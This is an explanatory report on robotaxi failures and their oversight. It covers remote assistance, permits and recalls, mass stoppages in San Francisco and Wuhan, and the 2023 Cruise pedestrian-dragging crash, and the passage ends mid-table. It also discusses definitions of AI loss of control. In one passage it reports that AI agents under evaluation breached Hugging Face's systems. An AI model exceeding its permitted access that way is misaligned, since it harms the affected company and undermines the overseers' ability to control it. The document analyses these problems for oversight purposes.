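# Robotaxi crashes as early warnings of AI failure: incidents, loss of control and the thresholds for deployment

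## How robotaxis are run and who can stop them

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire and drives itself within a set area, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. Its hardware and software, called an automated driving system, do all of the driving within stated limits, and no human is expected to take over immediately. In an ordinary car with driver-assistance features, by contrast, the person behind the wheel remains the driver. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and that project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, followed in San Francisco and has since closed. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox came later.

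Robotaxis are among the first AI systems to operate in public in large numbers with nobody at the controls. The public record of their failures is unusually full, and covers how the systems fail on real streets, who notices, and how long a company or regulator takes to act. Whether that record is an early warning about AI more generally depends on how closely other systems resemble a car that someone can switch off.

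Waymo runs by far the largest American robotaxi fleet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at 4,000 cars in October 2026, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. City estimates compiled by Bloomberg and reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) give San Francisco more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500. The larger cities add up to at least 3,600, so a total of about 4,000 is plausible. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

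Published counts of Waymo's service areas run from 13 to 15. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, both counted 14 at the start of September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, had 15 in October, and in November Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 and attributed the figure to the company. A count by name supports 14: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando, Houston, San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The company's lower figure may leave out an area that was not yet open to everyone. (Denver is a candidate, since Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone could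 now hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and did not list Denver with them.)

### One ride, from the kerb to an unplanned stop

A passenger orders a robotaxi by app, and it arrives empty. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street, and software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, set against a detailed map. Coverage can be poor right beside the car, because the bodywork blocks the lidar's view. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, studied a Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in October 2023. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) lists this blind zone among the reasons the software misjudged where the pedestrian was.

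The software then forecasts where each object will go. Shortly before that crash, the pedestrian stepped into a crosswalk ahead of the Cruise car, and within 0.2 seconds the software had predicted that she would cross the car's lane. The car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour during the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane, because the software predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. The forecast was correct about that lane, but Koopman objects that California's traffic code requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A car that relies on a forecast instead of slowing down has little safety margin left if the pedestrian does something else next.

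A planner uses the forecasts to pick a path and a speed, and the cycle repeats many times a second, too fast for anyone outside the car to take part in the decisions. Cruise's software also ran a "collision checker" as a backstop. On that drive, it flagged an imminent collision 0.41 seconds before impact, and the software sent commands to brake and steer 0.16 seconds later.

Suppose a removal van blocks the street and a worker is waving traffic around it, over the centre line. The planner finds no acceptable path, so the car stops and its software requests remote assistance. Remote assistants are off-site staff who answer such requests or suggest a path, usually without steering the car continuously. One of them looks at the camera video, confirms that the lane is closed and marks a way round. The car's own software still steers and brakes, whereas in remote driving a person does both from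 a distance.

Remote assistance suits a car that has stopped and can wait for help. Cruise's assistants were contractors in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles from San Francisco, and they did not watch each car all the time. In Koopman's timeline, they had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact. That delay is much too long for them to prevent a collision, or to prevent what the car does in the first few seconds after one.

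Later in the trip a sensor fails, and the software tries to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop for when the car cannot or should not continue. The name is misleading because, as Koopman points out, the stop is only meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and safety is explicitly outside the scope of SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the term. A car stopped across the doors of a fire station meets the definition. Getting to the stop can also do harm, since pulling over means driving a little further while relying on a picture of the scene that may be wrong. Even the "immediate stop" in Cruise's software was in practice a gradual slowing.

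### Operating limits and shared software

A robotaxi is supposed to drive only within its "operational design domain" (the roads, weather, speeds and areas for which the company designed the system). California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2026, requires a manufacturer to name these limits and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside them. Weather and road closures are harder to build into software than a boundary on a map, because they can arise in the middle of a trip. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of a driverless truck that police divert onto roads outside its limits. The truck may then need to stop in a "minimal risk condition" on a road that the police were presumably trying to keep clear.

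A robotaxi company generally runs one version of its driving software across the whole fleet, apart from staged releases and tests. This is its largest difference from a taxi company with 4,000 drivers, where one driver's bad habit endangers only the people near that driver. A bad rule in shared software will affect any car in the fleet that meets the conditions that trigger it, until engineers find and fix it. A good fix can also reach thousands of cars in days, faster than any driver training programme could achieve. If Waymo meets its target for 2027, both effects will apply to five times as many cars.

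### Who can stop a car

Only the driving software can act within a fraction of a second, and it responds only to problems it detects. If it misreads a scene without detecting a fault or flagging uncertainty, the car doesn't stop or send a request to the remote staff, who then have no particular reason to check on it. Once connected, the staff can keep a stationary car where it is or send someone to it. Cruise kept crews in San Francisco to recover disabled cars.

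A passenger can ask for a stop, but according to Hubbard, Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Bystanders can often keep a robotaxi in place by standing in front of it, since the software brakes for people, but they can't move it out of the way.

California is phasing in rules that give police and firefighters firmer formal powers. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must give emergency crews access to a manual override and a voice link that staff answer within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area by electronic message, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car commits a traffic violation, which creates a record but does not take the car off the street.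 According to the law firm Covington, in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police can issue these notices from 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

The company that runs the robotaxis can restrict them in more places than anyone else can. It can take its cars out of service, keep them off one kind of road, or change their software. Aguilar Prieto reported that in November 2026, after California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Waymo paused freeway rides across the country. The pause covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where Waymo also used freeways but California's order did not apply.

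### Permits, suspensions and recalls

In California, the DMV decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it.

The DMV issues permits in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver on board, then tests without one, and then applies for a deployment permit, which lets it operate outside a testing programme. Under the 2026 rules, a company testing ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the safety case. A company that already holds a deployment permit and wants to change its operating conditions must generally drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case.

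Once cars are in service, the DMV can attach a condition that the company must meet to keep its permit. The 2026 rules let the department restrict fleet size, location, speed or the weather in which cars operate when public safety requires it. A suspension withdraws the permission until the DMV restores it, while a revocation ends it. The older rules already allowed suspension either after notice or immediately. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, as it stood in 2024, the department ordinarily gave 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit. But it suspended Cruise immediately in October 2023, citing "an unreasonable risk to public safety" and setting no end date, according to the statement printed by Automotive Fleet. The rule for testing permits was stricter. Under the regulation quoted in the California DMV's order to Cruise,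 the department "shall" suspend immediately when a company's practice makes that necessary for the safety of people on the road.

The CPUC can grant, limit or withdraw permission for passenger service. In August 2026 it approved a Waymo expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). A company without CPUC permission could still test empty cars if it had the required DMV permits.

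The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates vehicles and their equipment rather than taxi services. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve them before they go on the road. Its main tool after that is the recall. A company that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate, press a company to issue a recall, and order one if the company refuses, though an order takes longer and the company can challenge it in court.

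A robotaxi recall is usually a software update to the whole fleet, whereas a recalled family car means a letter to the owner and a visit to a dealer. Sometimes the company has installed the update before it files the recall. A recall therefore doesn't imply that any robotaxi was taken out of service, and the filing doesn't prove that the update works. NHTSA also requires named companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order 2021-01.

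A state without a permit system cannot stop a robotaxi company by suspending its permit. Texas had no such system from 2017, when its legislature also barred cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, until a 2025 law created a state authorisation. Police could still enforce traffic law, injured people could sue, and NHTSA had the same powers as elsewhere, but the state had no ready-made way to order a company to stop carrying passengers at short notice.

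### Two thresholds

These powers involve two judgements. A deployment threshold is the evidence of safety required before a system may operate without a human driver or on a larger scale. An intervention threshold is the amount or kind of harm, risk or misconduct at which a regulator restricts a system already in use. Part of California's deployment threshold is 50,000 miles of testing, which measures how much the car has been tested rather than how often it crashes. The intervention threshold is "unreasonable risk", and officials have to decide case by case what meets it.

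The tools an agency has probably affect where the second threshold ends up in practice. An agency whose only strong response is to shut down a whole service has reason to wait for a serious incident. Being able to cap the cars' speed or close one district to them makes it easier to act on a near miss, although officials don't have to use these powers.

### Contained failure and loss of control

A failure is contained if its harm is limited in time and place and the system, its operator or people on the scene can stop it, even if it kills someone. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system cannot stop or correct it, though published definitions disagree about how long this must last.

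The strictest definition of loss of control is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. It requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition said "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording. The 2026 report explicitly distinguishes these scenarios from present-day cases of AI behaving in ways nobody intended. It concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, rather than the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens.

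Other bodies define loss of control more broadly, without requiring that control be hard to regain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) similarly describes it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

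Under the Panel's wording, a robotaxi is arguably out of control while it drives down a closed street and remote staff are still trying to connect. Under the International AI Safety Report's wording it is not, because the car is not a general-purpose system and its software plans routes through traffic, not ways around the people who can switch it off. Most importantly, control is easy to regain, because the car stops, a crew tows it, or the company grounds the fleet. The term "loss of control" is better reserved for this stricter sense, since the looser one would include any lorry with a stuck accelerator.

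Stopping one failure is only weak evidence that the next can be stopped, however. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People halted the incident, but the Panel concluded that this was no assurance that humans can reliably keep control of AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable. A robotaxi company that has stopped every faulty car so far can be somewhat more confident, because its cars do not look for loopholes in their safeguards, but it still has to show that the fault will not come back.

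Four questions therefore apply to every robotaxi failure:

1. Did the system recognise its failure?
2. Could a person stop it in time?
3. Was the harm bounded?
4. Could the operator prevent a repetition across the fleet?

Intervening "in time" has to mean intervening before the harm, and whether that is possible depends on the kind of failure. A remote assistant who takes five seconds to connect can easily help a car stuck behind a van, but is too late for a pedestrian under the bumper. A fleet may also commit the same minor violation for months, with each incident brief and nobody hurt, while repeated updates fail to fix it. The company can still park the cars, but until the problem is fixed it cannot keep them running and make them behave correctly. Among robotaxi failures, this is the closest to loss of control.

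## Cars that stop in the road: blocked streets and emergency scenes, 2022 to 2026

When a robotaxi's software cannot find a way forward, stopping usually makes its passengers and anyone directly ahead safer. But if the car blocks a narrow street, it may harm a patient half a mile away by holding up an ambulance. The planning software does not account for that patient, because the car's sensors cover only the street around it.

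Few of these stops involve a collision, so the federal crash-reporting order does not cover most of them. The public knows about them from city agencies, journalists and one set of figures that Waymo released at a state judge's request.

### Blocked fire crews in San Francisco

In April 2022 an empty Cruise car blocked the lane that a San Francisco fire engine needed on its way to a fire. The engine got through only when a refuse collector ran back to move a parked lorry. City officials told the CPUC that this slowed the response to a fire that injured people and damaged property. TTD's *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems*, a list from a federation of transport unions, dates the episode to 2023, but the Wired article it cites came out in May 2022. The unions have an interest in the matter because their members drive for a living, but they cite a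 press report for each entry.

Two months later a Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using at an active fire. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reported that the same thing nearly happened again in January 2023, but firefighters intervened. That month San Francisco's transport officials wrote to the CPUC in protest. They counted 92 incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022, most of them on the streets with the most traffic accidents or on bus and tram routes. They asked the state to slow a planned expansion because the city had no power to do so itself.

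Waymo's cars caused trouble too. TTD lists one, from a Mission Local report of May 2023, that kept moving at a fire scene and nearly ran over a hose and the firefighters. Crews sometimes had to break a car's window to take control of it. By August the city's first responders had logged 55 incidents for the year, according to The Hustle's *Where there's smoke, there's an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire*. (TTD gives the same number for blocked refuse lorries, so one of the two has probably mislabelled it.)

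Cruise and Waymo answered such complaints mainly by pointing to their crash records. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at mileage instead and calculated that about 60 run-ins with the fire department amounted to fewer than one per 60,000 miles of driving. One of its readers thought this was a poor result. At that rate, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would have such an incident every six years, whereas the reader guessed that ten ordinary drivers might recall one between them over ten years. Those ten drivers would cover a million miles, and robotaxis would have about 17 incidents over that distance. Nobody seems to have measured the human rate, but the reader's guess would have to be too low by more than a factor of ten for robotaxis to match human drivers, and the fire department presumably did not log every case.

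### August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's police and fire departments had both objected.

That weekend at least six Cruise cars stopped near a music festival and caused a long traffic jam. Cruise blamed "wireless connectivity issues" resulting from the crowd's use of the mobile network. If so, the crowd both made the streets harder to drive through and cut the cars off from the remote staff who were supposed to help in such conditions. A few days later another Cruise car drove past cones and got stuck in wet cement.

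The city then filed a motion asking the state to pause the expansion. The next day, 17 August, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency. According to Cruise, its car had identified the truck and braked, but the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light and the car could not stop in time. Drivers of emergency vehicles routinely use the oncoming lane in this way. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, with no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

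The city had reported blocked streets for more than a year without the DMV imposing any restriction, but the DMV acted within about a day of the crash. It was looking into several recent incidents, so the crash may have been the last of several reasons for acting. Even so, the sequence suggests that state officials treated a collision as a safety problem and a blocked fire engine as closer to a nuisance. Six weeks later, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over.

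### The power cut of 20 December 2025

By late 2025 Cruise had closed and Waymo's fleet was much larger. On Saturday 20 December a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Power returned to some districts that night, but SFist's *Waymo Cars Were Looking for Human Remote Confirmations at Intersections During Blackout* (2025) reported that others waited three days.

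The fullest account of what the cars did is Waymo's January filing to the CPUC (2026). Traffic signals began to go dark at about noon, and 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's software treats a dead signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then goes in turn, and the cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the power cut, Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. The company also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage.

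At some of those junctions, though, the software requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for the answer. The answer usually comes promptly, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their normal volume and the assistants fell behind. Waymo did not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. Nightfall and holiday weekend traffic are plausible reasons.

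Cars then stood at the junctions while they waited for an answer. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described vehicles stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, some of them in each other's way. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noted that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

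Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. A car with a poor connection cannot easily send video to an assistant or receive an answer. It is unclear how much this contributed to the delays, which Waymo attributed to the volume of requests without mentioning the networks.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It had been recalling some cars since 3 p.m., but only because its depots had lost power. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the streets, because every car already out still had to park or drive back through the same dark junctions. Most of the complaints to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m.

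The CPUC defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them in the affected area during those eleven hours. That is the number of stops, not cars, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the rest, about 63. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four successful crossings, so a system can block a city's streets even when it handles most dark signals correctly.

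Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later the company voluntarily released the total, while maintaining that such data are generally confidential. It did not disclose how long the stops lasted, and the total counts a stop of just over two minutes at a quiet junction the same as one of 40 minutes in front of an ambulance.

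### What the fire crews and dispatchers met

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed in February, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one of those delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency thought these figures were too low, because staff in an emergency have more urgent work than reporting robotaxi incidents. It also conceded that it could not use its records to cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

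Three of the incidents affected the fire department directly:

- At about 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
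- At 5:32 p.m. crews went to a fire near Grant Avenue in Chinatown, and the city sent the robotaxi companies an electronic message to avoid the area. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. A dispatcher who tried to get it moved was still on hold at 5:53.

The hotline failed at the same time as the cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

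Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up reporting problems to Waymo himself, which was the hotline's job. He texted the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 p.m. about the fire engine near Grant Avenue, and sent five messages over three hours. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the texts, and Mass Transit reprinted its story as *CA* (2026). Mawakana answered the first reports with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that her teams had cleared all the locations before 7 and should have told him.

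Waymo could have anticipated the hotline problem. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the matter only after the mayor sent a text, a workaround that was still necessary six months later.

### Failures with a shared cause

A robotaxi company can employ far fewer remote assistants than it has cars because, on an ordinary day, cars get into difficulty for unrelated reasons. One might be blocked by a removal van and another by a burst water main across town. Remote assistance fails when a single event causes many cars to need help at once.

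A simple queue with invented numbers, not Waymo's, shows how quickly this happens. Suppose 800 cars are in service, each needs help once every 80 minutes, and each request takes an assistant one minute. About 10 requests then arrive each minute. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, 15 assistants are plenty. More than 15 requests will arrive in only about one minute in twenty, and the short queue that results soon clears.

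Then the signals fail, and each moving car needs an answer every 20 minutes. Requests now arrive at 40 a minute, but the assistants, who spend one minute on each, can still answer only 15. After ten minutes about 200 cars are standing still. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as more cars stop. It levels off when 300 cars are still moving, because they generate 15 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle. The other 500 are stuck, each waiting about 33 minutes for an answer.

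In general, the number of stuck cars settles at *N* − *cT*, where *N* is the number of cars, *c* the number of requests the staff can answer per minute, and *T* the minutes each car drives between requests. (If the result is zero or less, no lasting queue forms.) Here that is 800 − 15 × 20 = 500. Doubling the staff to 30 still leaves 200 cars stuck in the road. Multiplying both the fleet and the staff by ten leaves 5,000 of 8,000 cars stuck, so hiring in step with growth doesn't reduce the share of cars that are stuck. If requests become rarer, so that each car again needs help only every 80 minutes, the original 15 assistants can clear the whole backlog.

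The real jam was probably milder than this example, given 1,593 stops among 829 cars over eleven hours, but without the durations nobody outside Waymo can tell how many cars were stopped at the worst moment. It was worse in one respect, because the backups, which could reasonably have covered for one another on an ordinary day, all depended on the same conditions. In March, Waymo told a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors that the surge that overwhelmed the assistants had also delayed answers on the hotline. Recovery crews presumably had to drive through congestion that the stalled cars had helped to cause, and the depots had no power.

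A traffic light outage also delays many human drivers at once, and they jam junctions too. But each driver can decide to go without contacting anyone for help, so their delays don't build up in a single queue of requests.

### Waymo's changes, and the Fourth of July

Most of Waymo's remedies reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. The company can now mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark signals as part of an outage and request fewer checks. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly rise. The Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* that the extra check, normally a safeguard, had been counterproductive. In such conditions, she said, the car should "trust its opinion and proceed", even without an answer. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and updated its training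 for first responders.

Letting the cars proceed without the check may be risky, since the check presumably exists because the software sometimes misjudges a junction. Waymo does not appear to have published how often assistants, when consulted about a dark signal, told the car not to go. If they almost never did, the check added delay and very little safety, and Waymo was right to relax it. If they refused one time in fifty, removing the check in a blackout sends some cars into junctions they should have stayed out of, at night and among confused drivers.

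Others disagreed about the kind of failure. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the cars and argued that they could have avoided the jams if the company had let them drive without the extra layer. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called it a failure of operational management rather than software. His description seems to better fit the hour before 5:55 p.m., when the company's backlog was growing and its fleet was still taking passengers. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he also argued that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

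In its February filing, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, similarly asked the state to require each company to have an emergency plan in proportion to its fleet and to test it in exercises with local agencies. It also wanted data on the number, duration and location of stops. Waymo argued that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the CPUC needed to address in its rule-making. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but, according to SFCTA, would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had per car. Without the staffing ratio, nobody outside the company can do the queue calculation with real numbers.

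US senator Ed Markey had meanwhile asked the companies about their remote staff. In a letter of 31 March 2026 urging NHTSA to investigate, he reported that the companies' standards and qualifications for these workers "vary widely" (Markey, 2026).

The next large test came on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered in San Francisco for the fireworks. This time Waymo had given the city an embedded contact, according to *Mid-Summer News* in Phil & Junko on AV Safety, a newsletter that Koopman co-writes. More than 30 cars still got stuck in the only car park for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said the cars travel in a line, and if the first doesn't know what to do, "the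 rest turn into paperweights". Several cars then ran out of battery in the traffic and had to be towed, according to Waymo's account in KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*.

A fix for dark signals could not have prevented this, because the signals were working. In both events, a citywide disruption put many cars in difficulty at once. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including football World Cup matches. Lurie, who had championed the industry, asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can handle major events before deploying them. Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area congressman, proposed a federal bill on hotlines and on training for first responders.

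### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The best-documented mass stoppage outside the United States involved Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports of its cars blocking roads. They sent officers to the scene and early the next day attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Nobody was hurt. GDN Online carried a Reuters report that quoted a video in which a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic and stayed in cars stopped in live lanes.

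About half an hour later, an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was the most likely reason so many cars had stopped together. Baidu had not given a cause at the time.

If Zhu is right, the Wuhan cars stopped because something they all depended on failed, while the streets were apparently normal. That would make Wuhan a clearer case of a shared cause than San Francisco, where Waymo's cars met real problems on the street, a few at a time, and got stuck because help was slow. The remedy for Wuhan would be a car that can get out of the traffic lane after losing its connection, since smarter behaviour at junctions would not have helped.

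### Austin, and a letter from the federal regulator

During a fatal mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car stalled in the path of emergency vehicles and briefly delayed an ambulance. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the delay did not affect any patient's outcome. Someone also shot at another Waymo car, whose passenger was unhurt. The entry is a short AI-generated summary of news reports, so its details deserve some caution. If it is accurate, the outcome was partly luck, because the harm a short delay causes depends on the condition of the patient in the ambulance. In late May, local media reported that a Waymo car in Dallas had partly blocked the route of fire engines heading for a burning block of flats.

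NHTSA's tone hardened between March and July 2026. In March its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, still distinguished cars that stop in lanes for long periods from those with more serious problems. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* described the less serious behaviours as "odd but annoying". On 8 July Morrison wrote to every developer of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). He called a car that cannot deal safely with first responders "a danger to the general public". He wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

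He called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". In automotive safety engineering, a functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in what a system is specified or able to do, rather than a broken part. It implies that the system as designed isn't good enough for conditions it will regularly meet, so a company can't resolve the problem by repairing a fault or apologizing for a rare event. Koopman welcomed the letter as federal recognition that safety involves more than crash rates.

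But it had little legal force. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) read it as a call to action rather than a binding rule, and Morrison set no standard for cars to meet. He named no company, though Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target. A week later, NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the issue, and Waymo declined to comment.

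Morrison promised to schedule meetings with the companies by the end of July "to hear your solutions" and did not ask for anything in writing. Axios described this more strongly, as a deadline for the companies to explain how they would fix the problem. No company's answer appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies promised or check whether they did it.

The closest thing to a public remedy was a recall by Zoox. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet marked with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox told NHTSA five days later and decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before the letter, so the recall was not a reply to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 cars, all of which had new software by 15 July.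 Zoox had found no similar events and no injuries.

Zoox updated its whole fleet 25 days after a single harmless incident. It helped that Zoox had to report the event under a federal exemption programme, and that a fault in detecting smoke is easier to define and patch than a tendency to jam in crowds. There is still no federal test for the second kind of problem. NHTSA is working on driving tests for automated vehicles and aims to have them by 2028.

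## The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped after the collision, as it should have, but then drove off again with her trapped underneath. This was the opposite of a stall, because the car moved when it should have stayed still. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how the company had dealt with officials, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to work out the technical causes. It filed both reports with the CPUC in January 2024, making public a timeline of the crash in hundredths of a second (Cruise, 2024). Cruise removed large parts of the engineering report that it considered confidential, and Stanford CIS noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Philip Koopman wrote two papers from the same documents. In *Lessons from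 the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) advised readers to presume that lawyers paid by Cruise had resolved any ambiguity in its favour. He and Exponent mostly agree about what the car did but differ about what it should have done. Because Cruise paid for the work, Exponent's findings against the company are especially credible.

### The crash second by second

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light on the north side of Market Street, in the lane nearest the kerb. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. On the far side, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The impact threw her into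 the path of the Cruise car.

The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her. They come from Exponent and from Koopman's timeline, which combines both reports.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
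| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software begins to lose track of her | about 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; this is the last moment when braking would avoid contact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
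| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
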